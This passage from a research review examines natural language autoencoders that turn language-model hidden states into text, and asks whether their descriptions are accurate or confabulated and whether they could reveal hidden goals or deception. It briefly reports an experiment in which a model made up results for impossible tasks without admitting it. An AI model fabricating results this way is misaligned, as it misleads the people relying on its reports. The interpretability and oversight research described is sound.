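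Denamganaï tried a similar swap on the systems that Anthropic had released for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Denamganaï passed each verbalizer's descriptions to the other system's reconstructor, which had to help pick out a true account of a conversation. For Qwen, the outside reconstructor did no worse than the verbalizer's own. For Gemma, the verbalizer's own reconstructor did 12 points better, but only when the true account kept its original wording. Private codes are a real possibility, but they seem to play at most a small part in these two systems.

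### Identifying a state without explaining it

Descriptions in ordinary English can still mislead. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a description with two parts, first that the hidden state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and second that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right hidden state, in which case deleting the second leaves the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words shift the reconstructed vector.

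Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of these claims were about the input text and none were about what the model was doing with it. They accept that the original report backs up its case studies with other methods, but are concerned that no such method exists for hidden goals or deception in a real model, where nobody independently knows the truth. They also object to how Anthropic presented the method to the public. Its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

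Šekrst and Geld want developers to list claims that explain a state separately from those that only identify it, and to demand more evidence as the stakes rise. Their proposed test for explanations would make routine use of the method from the couplet experiment. Researchers would edit an explanation and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the output doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support the explanation. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the outputs and check whether it behaves as the explanation predicts.

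Denamganaï measured how well the descriptions help a reader tell true from false. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, then wrote up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims. Another model, the judge, had to pick the true account using only a description of one hidden state from near the end of the conversation. The score is 0% if the description helps no more than one from an unrelated conversation, and 100% if the judge always chooses correctly. The judge scored 12% with descriptions for Qwen and about 25% with those for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% with the conversation itself. It did much better with Qwen's descriptions when the false options were accounts of other conversations, so those descriptions identified the conversation but gave little help with its details.

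The verbalizer may not be the cause, because a single hidden state need not contain every detail of a conversation. A linear probe applied directly to Qwen's hidden states scored only 17% on the same test, and most of this gain disappeared when the true account was reworded. Dingeto examined the same Qwen system on web text and also concluded that the missing details were largely absent from the hidden state. Replacing a specific claim with a false one noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The share of claims present in the hidden state is probably higher, since the test often misses content known to be there.

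A second experiment by Denamganaï gives clearer evidence against the verbalizers. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Denamganaï also ran each question without the hint to see whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe then compared pairs of hidden states, one from a case where the hint had changed the answer and one from a case where it hadn't. It ranked them correctly 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma, where chance is 50%. Yet none of the verbalizers' 465 descriptions for Qwen or 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The verbalizers therefore left out information that the hidden states contained, at least at the one position tested.

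### Better reconstruction and more false claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used a language model to check descriptions against the text the model under study had received. In the four systems released by Anthropic, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the descriptions' claims. The descriptions were still informative, since another language model, given only a description, picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

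Lek and colleagues also trained new systems on three open models and found that false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. An index of these claims and writing defects correlated with the FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also found that writing quality declined, but that the rate of false claims stayed flat. Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful in either study, but the studies used different models and judges, so it is not clear which study's result is more typical.

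One weakness of the reward is that it depends only on the average of the hidden states that fit a description. If μ(*z*) is that average, the lowest possible expected loss is

$$2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero. The lowest loss is therefore 2 with or without the description, so the loss doesn't reward the verbalizer for providing this true and useful fact.

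To fix this, Lek and colleagues developed Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the hidden state, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" lets the reconstructor choose right, so the description now earns a reward. On all three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness, while false claims and writing defects increased less. The researchers acknowledge that it can still reward false claims, because it rewards whatever helps to predict the hidden state.

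### What a model doesn't report when asked

Descriptions are most valuable if they reveal something that people couldn't learn by asking the model. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They asked it to judge a blogger's age group, the period a book was written in, or an essay writer's native language. They removed texts that gave the answer away and phrased each question in 32 ways. They gave the model either the text or descriptions of several hidden states recorded while it read the text. With almost every phrasing, it answered more accurately from the descriptions.

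The hidden states evidently contained clues that Qwen didn't use when asked. The text contained the information too, since Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. The verbalizer may have done some of the inference. It was first trained on descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it to infer a date or a nationality from stylistic clues.

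Another test used questions that Qwen3-8B had got wrong by choosing the answer a misleading mark pointed to. The descriptions had to reveal whether the mark had caused the mistake. Scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training but not in the next 400. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what a model would otherwise have done. Denamganaï's probes found such information in two other models, so the verbalizer is the limiting factor in at least some cases.

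In a third test, the researchers gave the model impossible office tasks and kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as invented. Results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare systems.

They did find several ways to improve the descriptions:

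- The verbalizer received hidden states from 28 layers instead of one, which helped it to report content that is clearest in early layers.
- It also received a weighted average of hidden states from earlier in the text, which improved its estimates of when a book was written.
- In the last 50 rounds of training, a judge rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When the researchers did it throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague.

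The combined system did better than the original on most of the tests, though not at detecting the influence of the misleading mark or estimating a blogger's age.

Scores on estimating the dates of books and on describing how the model solved math problems declined after the early rounds of training, even as reconstruction continued to improve. One version that received 12 neighboring hidden states copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the original. Much of a good reconstruction score can come from repeating the input. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system.

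Mossing is also an author of the original report, so this paper is the closest thing to a reply from that report's authors. It doesn't cite Šekrst and Geld or Denamganaï, but it also argues that text can satisfy the reconstruction loss without being useful to a reader. It calls for training objectives closer to what auditors need.

### Training the model under study

Dingeto argues that the model under study should be trained too. One obvious way is to add a loss that pulls each hidden state toward its own reconstruction, but in Dingeto's experiments this made the hidden states lose information that probes could previously decode. The model can lower this loss by dropping whatever the reconstruction misses.

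Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, starts with content chosen in advance, such as whether particular words occur in the text. Linear decoders learn to predict this content from the hidden state while the model trains on its usual task, again with the joint objective as the loss. On the artificial texts, newly trained verbalizers then described the chosen content almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared.

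The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. With 64 chosen words, new probes detected whether a word was present with a ranking accuracy of 97% to 99%, compared with 77% to 80% without RECAP. The loss in the model's ability to predict text was too small to distinguish from zero with 64 words, but clearly larger with 512. A new verbalizer described the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, although it almost never did so without RECAP.

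People could still use a probe to check a verbalizer's claims about the chosen words. Dingeto tested this by editing descriptions to contain false claims while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The score was then little help in detecting the false claims, but the probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time. Without RECAP, the probe did no better than chance. Dingeto did not test whether the model uses the chosen content, which could be an unused copy like the spare unit in the XOR network.
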